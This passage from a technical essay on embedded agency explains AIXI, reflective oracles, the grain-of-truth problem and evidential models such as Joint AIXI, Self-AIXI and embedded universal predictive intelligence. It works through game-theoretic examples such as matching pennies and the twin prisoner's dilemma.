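- *q* is a program for a universal computer *U*, and represents one way the environment might work. The last sum covers every program that outputs exactly the observations and rewards $o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m$ in response to the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$.
- Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. If only two programs fit everything the agent has seen, one of 10 bits and one of 12, the shorter has four times the weight of the longer. The agent therefore gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent.
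- The square bracket contains the total reward from now until the end.
- The alternating sums and maxima describe planning. The agent adds up over everything it might see next, and assumes that it will take the best action at every later step.
- The argmax picks the action with the highest weighted total.

AIXI considers every computable environment, but no program can compute AIXI's own choices, because weighting those environments requires knowing which programs eventually produce a given output and which run forever. So none of the environments it considers contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the world does contain one, the true environment is missing from AIXI's hypotheses, and theorems that assume it is among them don't apply.

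AIXI may still predict well in such a world, because its total prediction error exceeds that of any computable predictor by only a bounded amount. But according to Demski and Garrabrant, the existing proofs that AIXI *acts* well all assume that its hypotheses include the true environment. Nobody knows how well it would act if that assumption were false.

An agent still can't include itself among its hypotheses if both it and the programs it considers get more computing power. Suppose the hypotheses included programs with a halting oracle, which determines whether any ordinary program ever stops. An agent that reasoned perfectly about those programs would need a stronger oracle, so it would still be missing from its own hypotheses.

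### The grain-of-truth problem

Game theorists met this difficulty before AIXI existed. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and always does what is best given those beliefs. The beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's beliefs meet this condition, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only her own strategy.

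The theorem doesn't explain how to find beliefs that meet this condition. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small case where this is easy. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a set round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. One of these strategies never defects first. With the payoffs used earlier (3, 2, 1 and 0), a player who expects her opponent to start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9, which is another of these strategies, unless she cares very little about later rounds. Whatever probabilities she gives to these strategies, her best reply is one of them, so each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth.

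This stops working if the players also consider tit for tat. Someone who might be facing tit for tat has a reason to try cooperating again after a defection, which none of the original strategies ever does. Call the players Alice and Bob:

1. Alice adds tit for tat to the strategies Bob might be using, and her best policy becomes one that was not on the list.
2. To keep a grain of truth about Alice, Bob has to add her new policy to his own list. This changes what is best for him.
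3. Alice now has to add Bob's new policy, which may change her best policy again.

The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) mentions two easy ways to include the best replies, but neither is of much use. If each player considers only the strategies of one particular Nash equilibrium, she has nothing to learn. The class of all possible strategies is uncountable, so no prior can give every strategy in it positive probability.

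### Reflective oracles

Two programs that simulate each other never finish, as with CopyBot in the prisoner's dilemma. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) replaces the simulation with an oracle *O* that can answer questions about programs that themselves use *O*. A query consists of such a program *M*, which may also toss coins, and a threshold *p*, a fraction between 0 and 1. The oracle reports, roughly, whether *M* returns 1 with a probability greater than *p*.

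For programs that always stop and return 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective if it satisfies two conditions:

$$\Pr(M^O = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(O(M,p) = 1) = 1,$$

$$\Pr(M^O = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(O(M,p) = 1) = 0.$$

Here $M^O$ is the output of *M* when run with access to *O*. If *M* returns 1 with probability exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer or randomize between them with any probability. Separate calls are independent, even if they repeat the same query.

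This freedom resolves the case of a program that does the opposite of what the oracle says it will do:

```
def Contrary():
    return 1 - O(Contrary, 1/2)
```

Let *x* be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Contrary then returns 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If 1 − *x* were more than a half, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, so *x* would be 1 and Contrary would never return 1. If 1 − *x* were less than a half, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, so Contrary would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so *x* must be exactly a half, and the oracle and Contrary each give 0 and 1 with equal probability. With a threshold of 0.3 instead, by the same argument, the program returns 1 with probability 0.3 and the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7.

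### Why a reflective oracle exists

The oracle has to satisfy its conditions for every program at once, including programs that ask about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this is possible by treating the oracle as a fixed point:

1. Take a table with a number between 0 and 1 for every query and every program. A query's number is a guess at the probability that the oracle answers 1, and a program's number is a guess at the probability that it returns 1. A program that has already run for a while counts as a separate program.
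2. Correct the queries. If the number for *M* is above *p*, the new number for the query (*M*, *p*) is 1. If it is below *p*, the new number is 0. If it equals *p*, any number from 0 to 1 is acceptable.
3. Correct the programs by looking one step ahead. A program that stops gets the number it returns. One that tosses a coin or calls the oracle gets the average of the numbers for the states it might reach next, weighted by their probabilities in the table.
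4. Look for a table that counts as a correction of itself. The numbers for its queries then describe a reflective oracle.

An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists. The theorem requires each table's acceptable corrections to form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two is also acceptable. It also requires that if a sequence of tables and a sequence of their corrections both converge, the limit of the corrections is an acceptable correction of the limiting table. Both requirements hold because the oracle can give any answer at equality. If the oracle had to give a definite answer there, the correction would jump between 0 and 1, and no table could be correct about Contrary.

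### Matching pennies between two programs

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read and correctly predict each other. If the first plays heads, the second plays tails. But then the first would have played tails and the second heads, so no pair of definite choices is consistent.

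Fallenstein and colleagues instead have each player ask the oracle which action is better. Let *W*(*a*) be a program for the world with the player's own action set to *a*, and let *u* be her utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. She considers a program *E* that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[u(W(1))] - \mathbb{E}[u(W(0))] + 1}{2}.$$

This is above a half exactly when action 1 is better than action 0. She then takes the action *O*(*E*, 1/2).

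Let action 1 be heads, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. Heads wins for the first player with probability $s_2$ and tails with probability $1 - s_2$, so her program *E* returns 1 with probability $s_2$. The second player's program returns 1 with probability $1 - s_1$. If $s_2$ were above 1/2, the oracle would make the first player always choose heads and therefore the second always choose tails, so $s_2$ would be 0, a contradiction. If $s_2$ were below 1/2, the first would always choose tails and the second always heads, so $s_2$ would be 1, also a contradiction. Therefore $s_2$ is 1/2, and a similar argument shows that $s_1$ is too.

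The game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to mix heads and tails evenly. The mixing comes from the oracle, which has to randomise when the two actions are equally good, and not from an instruction in either player's program.

The result holds for any finite number of such players. Their probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the queries they make, and for every equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. Opponents are part of the program *W*, whereas classical game theory has to list the players separately from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues compare the oracle's conditions to ratifiability. A player who is sure she will play heads should expect an accurate opponent to play tails, so heads no longer looks best to her. If she is instead sure she will toss a fair coin, tossing it still looks best.

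### A class that contains its own best agents

Leike and colleagues apply reflective oracles to agents that have to learn. Their class of environments contains everything that a probabilistic program with access to a particular reflective oracle can produce. Some of these programs never output anything, so the probabilities of their outputs add up to less than 1. The oracle distributes the missing probability consistently.

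They prove that a Bayesian average over all the environments in this class, with a prior like AIXI's, is itself in the class. They also prove that every environment in the class has an optimal policy that a program with the oracle can compute. To choose between two actions, the program makes the same kind of query as in matching pennies, using each action's long-run value. If the values are equal, either answer gives an optimal action.

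A program with the oracle can also compute a Bayesian agent's best policy, because that policy is the optimal one for the agent's average over environments. The class therefore includes any computable game played against such an agent, and every agent of this kind gives that game a positive probability. Alice no longer has to add Bob's best policy to her list, because the list already contains it, along with tit for tat and every other computable policy.

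If the agents know the game and one another's policies, there is also a set of policies, computable with the oracle, in which each policy is the best reply to the others. The policies remain best replies even after moves that no agent following them would make, a property called subgame perfection.

The class is also closer to being computable than it looks. Leike and colleagues construct a reflective oracle that is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge to each of the oracle's answers, although it can't determine how close each guess is. At stage *k*, the program guesses the oracle's probabilities for the first *k* queries in multiples of $2^{-k}$ (1/1,024 at stage 10). It runs the programs in those queries for *k* steps and rejects the guess if the results already show that it violates the oracle's conditions. Otherwise it refines the guess at the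 next stage, and backtracks if no refinement works. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the program eventually settles on an acceptable series of refinements.

Reflective oracles can't serve as halting oracles. If they could, a program could use one to calculate the limit-computable oracle's answer about itself, instead of asking for it, and then do the opposite with certainty. Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the version of AIXI with these hypotheses an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach to embedded agents, partly because nobody has shown the original AIXI to be as easy to approximate.

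### Learning to play an unknown game

A grain of truth lets an agent learn to predict what it sees, but doesn't ensure that the agent plays well. A Bayesian agent may wrongly believe that departing from its routine would be disastrous, and so never try it.

Leike and colleagues illustrate this with repeated matching pennies between agents that don't know what game they are playing. The first agent repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds but would win all of them if it always played heads. The second would win every round by playing the opposite of the first's pattern. But under some priors, each agent thinks that departing from its routine would very probably end all reward forever. Neither ever does, so they never reach an equilibrium, even though each assigns the true environment a positive probability.

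Thompson sampling avoids this by adding exploration. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for some time, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents do this in a computable game, the probability that any given agent's policy is within ε of a best reply tends to 1, for every ε above 0. The agents don't need to know the game beforehand. The result doesn't extend to situations that never arise, because the agents can't learn how the others would respond there, so the equilibrium they approach may not be subgame perfect.

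### Bayesian players in a known game

Kalai and Lehrer's original question was about Bayesian players who don't explore in this way. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove a solution to it. They provide one by constructing a strategy ζ that a program with the oracle can compute. For every strategy π in the class, there is a constant *c* > 0 with

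$$\zeta \geq c\,\pi,$$

which means that ζ gives every sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that π gives it. A player who models her opponents as ζ therefore can't rule out any strategy in the class, and her best reply is again in the class.

A weighted average of all the strategies would be the natural choice for ζ, but weights like AIXI's may add up to less than 1, and a program can only approximate them from below. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with self-reference. The program for ζ obtains its own source code by quining and queries the oracle about the probabilities it will produce once the oracle has filled in the missing probability.

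They then prove that if all players in a computable repeated game form beliefs in this way, they almost surely play approximately as in an ε-Nash equilibrium from some round on. Each player must know her own payoffs and see everyone's moves, but she doesn't need to know the others' payoffs or that they are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian always has a best policy that doesn't randomise.

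Earlier theorems seemed to show that nothing like this was possible. John Nachbar had shown that in many repeated games, no class of strategies can meet several reasonable conditions at once. One condition is that for every random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random strategy gives more than some fixed probability. The new class fails this condition because it contains a strategy that, in round *t*, does the opposite of the action the oracle gives for the *t*th program on a list of all programs. Any deterministic strategy is somewhere on that list, so in some round it takes an action that this strategy never takes.

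Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that when small random amounts are added to the payoffs in a game like matching pennies, the players almost never learn to predict each other. Rational players randomize between actions only when the actions are exactly equal in value, and random payoffs make exact equality infinitely unlikely. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it can't include arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. They add that the probabilities the oracle fills in influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two actions exactly equal in value. This answers the objection, but it makes the result rely heavily on the oracle, because ordinary players have nothing that adjusts their beliefs until two actions are exactly equal in value.

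For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues give more complete proofs of the 2016 results and extend them to players with different sets of actions. The players don't have to know at first that other players exist. But their prior must add up to 1, and a program must be able to estimate it to any precision, because otherwise Thompson sampling might fail to draw an environment. The same methods apply to agents that are uncertain about their own future actions, which the next section discusses.

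### One shared oracle and a free choice of action

Reflective oracles don't give an account of logical uncertainty. Demski and Garrabrant note that these agents, like AIXI, have unlimited processing power and know all the consequences of their beliefs. An agent can estimate how likely it is to take one of its two actions by querying the oracle about its own program with different thresholds. Each query halves the remaining range, so twenty queries narrow the probability to about one part in a million. The agent can work out everything except how the oracle will answer when its two actions tie. Wyeth and Hutter add that it is unclear how this model would treat an agent that improves itself, because computing power in the model is unlimited.

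The results also depend on which oracle the agents have. For example, a program might query the oracle on whether the program itself will return 1 with probability above a half, and then return the answer. One reflective oracle makes it always return 1, another makes it always return 0, and a third makes it return each half the time. The choice of oracle also changes the outcome in the game of chicken from the section on simulated predictors, where swerving pays 0.8, going straight pays 1 if the other driver swerves, and a crash pays 0. One oracle makes the first driver go straight and the second swerve, and another does the reverse. With a third, each goes straight with probability 0.2, and they crash 4 per cent of the time. The drivers avoid a commitment race only because a shared oracle already determines who gives way. If each consulted a different oracle that favoured her, both would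 go straight. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share an oracle, though they suggest that it may suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

These agents also treat their own action as a free input. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that each agent has the program *W*(*a*), in which someone has already replaced the agent's action with *a*. This avoids the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, but it requires someone to mark the agent's place in the world. Their only condition on *W*(*a*) is that it agree with the real world for the action the agent actually takes. If an agent takes the five, a model in which the ten is worth nothing also meets this condition. The theory therefore assumes the right hypotheticals and does not explain where they come from.

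The slot contains only one agent, even if the world also contains a copy of her. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against her exact copy, defecting therefore looks better to her by 1 with the usual payoffs, just as causal decision theory favoured defecting in the twin dilemma. When the payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the difference is 1/3, so her program *E* returns "defect" with probability 2/3 and the oracle must return "defect". Her copy gets the same answer, so both defect and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating.

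The version of GroundedFairBot that queries an oracle cooperates with its copy, so using an oracle doesn't explain why the two agents defect. They defect because each uses causal decision theory. Leike and colleagues' learning agents have the same limitation within each round, because each treats its next action as independent of everyone else's, given what has happened so far. In a repeated game they may still cooperate for the sake of later rounds, but never because a copy's choice will match their own.

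## Agents that predict their own actions along with the world

Two copies of a reflective-oracle agent defect against each other because each treats its own action as a free input that provides no evidence about the other copy. Several models instead use self-prediction, in which an agent assigns probabilities to its own future actions as well as to its future observations. If a single set of beliefs covers both, an action can be evidence about the rest of the world, including any copies of the agent.

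Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in this direction in 2012 with their theory of space-time embedded intelligence. In the most extreme of its several degrees of embedding, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment, and the machine can presumably read or overwrite those bits like any others. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embedded agents, but they aren't convinced that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. It is hard to prove anything about how well an agent chooses if the theory doesn't specify a set of possible actions.

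### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter's own model changes AIXI much less. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and return percepts, each of which consists of an observation and a reward. The hypotheses of Joint AIXI produce the whole history, actions included. A universal distribution $\xi_U$ gives each hypothesis ν a prior weight $w_\nu$, with more weight for simpler ones. When the agent has seen the history *h* and considers an action *a*, the weight of ν becomes

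$$w_\nu \cdot \frac{\nu(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)}.$$

Hypotheses that made the action likely therefore gain weight before the agent has seen any result. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely given *h*, and one assigns probability 0.8 to *a* while the other assigns 0.2. The agent then evaluates *a* as if the first hypothesis were four times as likely as the second. This reweighting makes Joint AIXI an evidential agent. AIXI's weights don't shift like this because its programs don't predict actions.

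Researchers had usually assumed that this obvious way of embedding AIXI would fail, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter consider what may be the simplest environment, in which the agent picks 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, Joint AIXI's probability for the correct reward does not converge to 1. The product of its probabilities for all the rewards so far tends to 0, while the corresponding product for AIXI stays above a fixed positive number. The proof adapts a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane that a universal predictor can fail to learn that every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it.

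The theorem assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because Joint AIXI's real choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, so it is difficult to guarantee anything about those choices. The harmful sequence of actions can't be computable, and the agent might never produce it.

The failure is also milder than it sounds. Some programs stop after a finite output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that if the agent rescales these probabilities at every step to add up to 1, its probability for the correct percept tends to 1 in any computable deterministic environment that never stops responding, whatever the actions. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the correct and wrong rewards, so even without it, the agent in the example eventually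 gives the wrong reward almost no probability. The missing probability belongs to hypotheses in which the history ends.

Wyeth and Hutter think this repair probably doesn't extend to environments that involve chance, but they leave that question open, along with whether Joint AIXI behaves well when it chooses its own actions and how fast it learns. One variant avoids the failure by turning each joint hypothesis into an environment and adjusting its weight only for how well it predicts percepts. This mixture includes hypotheses that treat actions as evidence and hypotheses that don't, but it weights them all by a causal standard. It gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI gives it.

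### Evidence from the next action or from the whole policy

An agent that makes a series of choices could treat only its next action as evidence, or everything it plans to do. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study both options. In their model, a hidden state of the world may influence the agent's actions as well as its percepts. They find two natural ways to extend EDT to a series of decisions:

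- **Action-evidential** decision theory conditions on the next action only.
- **Policy-evidential** decision theory conditions on what the agent would do in every situation until the end of its life.

CDT has only one natural extension, because intervening on later actions provides no evidence about what comes before them. Joint AIXI is action-evidential.

One of their examples is a version of the smoking lesion problem. Half the population has a parasite that makes people ill and attracts them to cats. Eighty per cent of infected people and 20 per cent of healthy people would pet a kitten. Petting has a utility of 1 and illness has a utility of −10. EDT values petting at −7 and not petting at −2, so it recommends not petting. CDT leaves the probability of infection at a half and values petting at −4 and not petting at −5, so it recommends petting.

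In the sequential version, the agent may first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. A policy-evidential agent reasons at the start that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as a sign that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent draws no such conclusion until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor.

In a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent may look into box B before choosing. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, and the agent initially gives a full box a probability of one half. Everitt and colleagues calculate these values:

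| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Look, then take one box** | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| **Look, then take both** | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| **Don't look, take one box** | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| **Don't look, take both** | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

An action-evidential agent expects that if it looks, it will see a full box half the time, and after that its choice gives it no new evidence about the contents. For a policy-evidential agent, looking and then taking one box has a value of 990,000, because that plan is evidence that the box is full. But once the agent has seen the million, it takes both boxes, as in the transparent Newcomb problem. Everitt and colleagues allow only policies that the agent would still follow at each later step, so both kinds of evidential agent take one box without looking. Conditioning on a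 whole policy therefore doesn't make an agent updateless, because the agent still revises its beliefs when it sees something.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither EDT nor CDT is the final answer, since each does badly in some of their examples. They add that their model can't represent the logical link between an agent and an opponent with the same source code, because that link isn't causal.

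### An agent with a separate model of itself

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy but keeps that uncertainty separate from its beliefs about the world. It has a mixture ξ of environments and a mixture ζ of policies that it might be following. At each step, it picks the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will act as ζ predicts from then on.

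Although the agent plans only one step ahead, its policy can keep improving. Each choice slightly improves on what ζ predicted. As these choices accumulate in the history, ζ learns to predict them, so the next one-step plan starts from a better policy. Catt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually behaves like AIXI, which plans over its whole future.

Catt and colleagues assume that the policies the agent considers include the one it follows, but they don't show how to find such a set. This is another grain-of-truth problem. Wyeth and colleagues solve it with reflective oracles, which let them build a self-predictive agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

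Self-AIXI still treats its policy and its environment as independent. Its actions change only its beliefs about its policy, and its percepts change only its beliefs about the environment. Wyeth and Hutter show that under the same assumption, the environment part of a joint distribution is AIXI's mixture. So Self-AIXI can be sure that it is about to cooperate and still learn nothing from this about what its twin will do.

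### Whole universes as hypotheses

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues, mostly at Google, removes that independence. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a *universe* λ, which gives probabilities for the whole sequence of the agent's actions and percepts. The agent's beliefs are a weighted average ρ of these universes. Its probabilities ρ(*a* | *h*) for its own next action are its self-model, and its probabilities ρ(*e* | *ha*) for the next percept are its environment model. It updates the weights twice per step, first on its action and then on the percept:

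$$w(\lambda \mid ha) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}, \qquad w(\lambda \mid hae) = w(\lambda \mid ha)\,\frac{\lambda(e \mid ha)}{\rho(e \mid ha)}.$$

When choosing a policy, the agent sets its self-model aside and looks for the policy that would earn the most reward if percepts follow ρ(*e* | *ha*). Meulemans and colleagues call this the embedded best response. They use action-evidential decision theory, as in Joint AIXI, and leave out policy-evidential and functional decision theory because these are hard to formalise in their setting.

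They also study agents that plan only a few steps ahead and then rely on the self-model, as Self-AIXI does. With a one-step plan, the agent picks

$$\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\rho(e \mid ha)}\big[(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma\,V_\rho(hae)\big],$$

where *r* is the next reward, γ a discount factor and $V_\rho$ the value the agent expects if it goes on acting as its self-model predicts. Once the self-model has learned to predict *k*-step planning, planning *k* more steps gives the effect of 2*k*, and so on. Under further assumptions, such an agent ends up planning without limit.

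Meulemans and colleagues describe these agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in. If every hypothesis is deterministic, considering an action rules out all universes in which the agent doesn't take it, and the agent picks the action that leaves the best universes. This avoids counterpossibles because each universe is a consistent world with its own program for the agent. The approach resembles Jessica Taylor's policy-dependent source code, except that here the prior determines which other programs the agent considers and how likely each is.

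### The twin prisoner's dilemma

This example uses the earlier payoffs: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector, whose opponent gets 0. An agent thinks its opponent is probably a copy and considers three universes. In the first both players cooperate, in the second both defect, and in the third each tosses its own fair coin. The weights on these universes are illustrative.

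| | Before considering an action | Given "I cooperate" | Given "I defect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0 |
| **Both defect** | 0.45 | 0 | 0.90 |
| **Independent coin tosses** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Probability that the twin cooperates** | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| **Expected payoff** | | 1.90 | 1.10 |

The agent cooperates, although its action doesn't cause the twin's in any of the three universes. Its action is informative only because the agent doesn't know which universe it is in. A causal agent with the same beliefs would use the probability of 0.50 for both options, value cooperation at 1 and defection at 2, and defect.

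Meulemans and colleagues use information theory to measure how strongly a prior links the agent to its environment. For a universe made up of the policy π and the environment ν, the degree of functional similarity is

$$S = \log \frac{w(\pi, \nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

In the example, "both cooperate" has weight 0.45. If the agent's policy and its twin's were independent, the weight would be 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20. This makes *S* about 1.15 bits. An agent's total prediction error in a universe of weight *w* is at most −log *w*. Here the bound is 1.15 bits for the embedded agent and 2.30 bits for one that keeps its beliefs separate, though their actual errors may not differ. Averaged over the linked prior, the embedded agent never predicts worse than the other.

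A prior that favours short descriptions produces the link without the designer having to add it. A universe where two agents run the same program takes fewer bits to describe than one where they run different programs, so such a prior favours universes with similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a universal prior of this kind, the agent's policy and its environment always share some information. This is a good reason to reject independence, but it isn't enough for cooperation. With these payoffs, the agent needs a match probability above 0.75, as calculated earlier, and the theorem guarantees only that the link is greater than zero.

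### Embedded equilibria

The definition of a Nash equilibrium holds the other players' strategies fixed, which is wrong for copies, so Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives. Both definitions draw on Kalai and Lehrer's work on subjective equilibria and on the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's "dependency equilibria".

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best response to its beliefs about the universe, including itself and how its behaviour correlates with that of others. Nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs, but agents may disagree about what would follow from moves that nobody makes. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium, the agents respond optimally given their true similarities, and they all evaluate alternatives in the same way. Mutual cooperation between twins can then be stable, although it is not a Nash equilibrium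 of the one-shot game.

The main convergence theorem for learning agents concerns repeated games in which everyone sees all the moves and knows her own payoffs. It has two conditions:

- **Grain of truth.** The agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the agent itself.
- **Grain of uncertainty.** The agent gives every possible history a probability above 0.

Under these conditions, the agents' predictions converge to the true probabilities, and their play comes within any chosen ε of a subjective embedded equilibrium. The ε measures how far their beliefs are from the truth, since each agent responds perfectly to its beliefs. Reaching an embedded equilibrium requires additional conditions. In more general environments, where each agent sees different things, the result is a weaker, correlated version of the subjective equilibrium.

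The theorem doesn't imply that copies will cooperate, because that depends on the prior. An agent whose prior treats its policy and its environment as independent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, and the theorem covers that agent too. Two such agents can satisfy both conditions and defect forever.

The grain of truth is also harder to obtain than usual. In standard models, the true environment doesn't depend on how the agent plans. Here the true universe contains the agent, so changing the agent's prior or planning method also changes the universe that the prior has to include.

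### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues meet this condition in two ways. They extend reflective oracles to hypotheses about whole universes, and they introduce the reflective universal inductor, which predicts sequences over a wide class of universes and which they prove exists. Programs in those universes may use the inductor to make their own predictions. The inductor can therefore predict an agent that plans with it, along with other agents that do the same.

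Agents with a reflective oracle have to build their predictions from the oracle's answers about single programs, whereas the inductor provides a prediction model directly. In both versions, agents can predict one another without an endless chain of "I predict that you predict that I predict". Both are idealised constructions, so they don't explain how an agent with limited computing power should reason about a choice it hasn't yet worked out. The embedded agent's uncertainty is about which program is producing its history.

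Agents built on foundation models, which are large networks trained to predict sequences, predict their own actions together with their observations, and several agents may come from the same base model. Meulemans and colleagues therefore also consider embedded Bayesian agents a useful theoretical model of these present-day systems. They chose evidential reasoning partly because foundation models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow causal interventions.

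By their own account, though, current training mostly uses the predictive network as a starting point for a policy, which reinforcement learning then adjusts according to past rewards. This training doesn't have the network use its predictions about itself to plan. The convergence theorems also require exact Bayesian updating and a grain of truth, so they don't show that copies of a trained model will cooperate.

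### Actions the agent is nearly sure not to take

All the evidential models in this section avoid 0/0 by giving every action a positive probability. Everitt and colleagues require this explicitly, though they acknowledge that the agent's actual policy is deterministic, so the model doesn't match it. Joint AIXI's universal distribution already gives every finite history a positive probability. In the model of Meulemans and colleagues, the grain of uncertainty gives every action a positive probability, and including a single universe in which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this.

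The conditional probabilities then exist, but they can still be bad guides to action. Suppose that an agent facing its exact twin considers these three universes:

- Both defect (weight 0.989).
- Both cooperate (weight 0.001).
- The agent cooperates because of a slip that doesn't affect its twin, which defects (weight 0.010).

The agent is 98.9 per cent sure that it will defect. If it conditions on cooperating, only the last two universes remain, and the slip is ten times as likely as mutual cooperation. The twin then cooperates with probability 1/11, so cooperating seems to be worth about 0.18, while defecting is worth 1. The agent therefore defects. But if their shared program had returned "cooperate", the twin would have cooperated too, and each would have got 2. This is the cosmic-ray problem from the first section, with a slip in place of the damaged circuit.

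Learning doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. An accurate self-model gives a low probability to any action the agent never takes, but the value of that action depends only on the relative weights of the few universes in which the agent does take it. The convergence theorem covers predictions after actions that occur and doesn't limit the error in predictions about other actions. For example, an agent that always defects never observes what happens when it cooperates.

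A preference for short descriptions may help, because a slip that affects only one of two identical programs takes extra bits to describe. A universal prior may therefore give more weight to universes in which both programs change together. How much more depends on the details of the prior, and Meulemans and colleagues' theorem about shared information doesn't determine the amount. Random exploration doesn't reliably help because, as Slepnev noted, copies would have to explore at the same moments. Otherwise the agent usually sees its twin defect when it tries cooperating.
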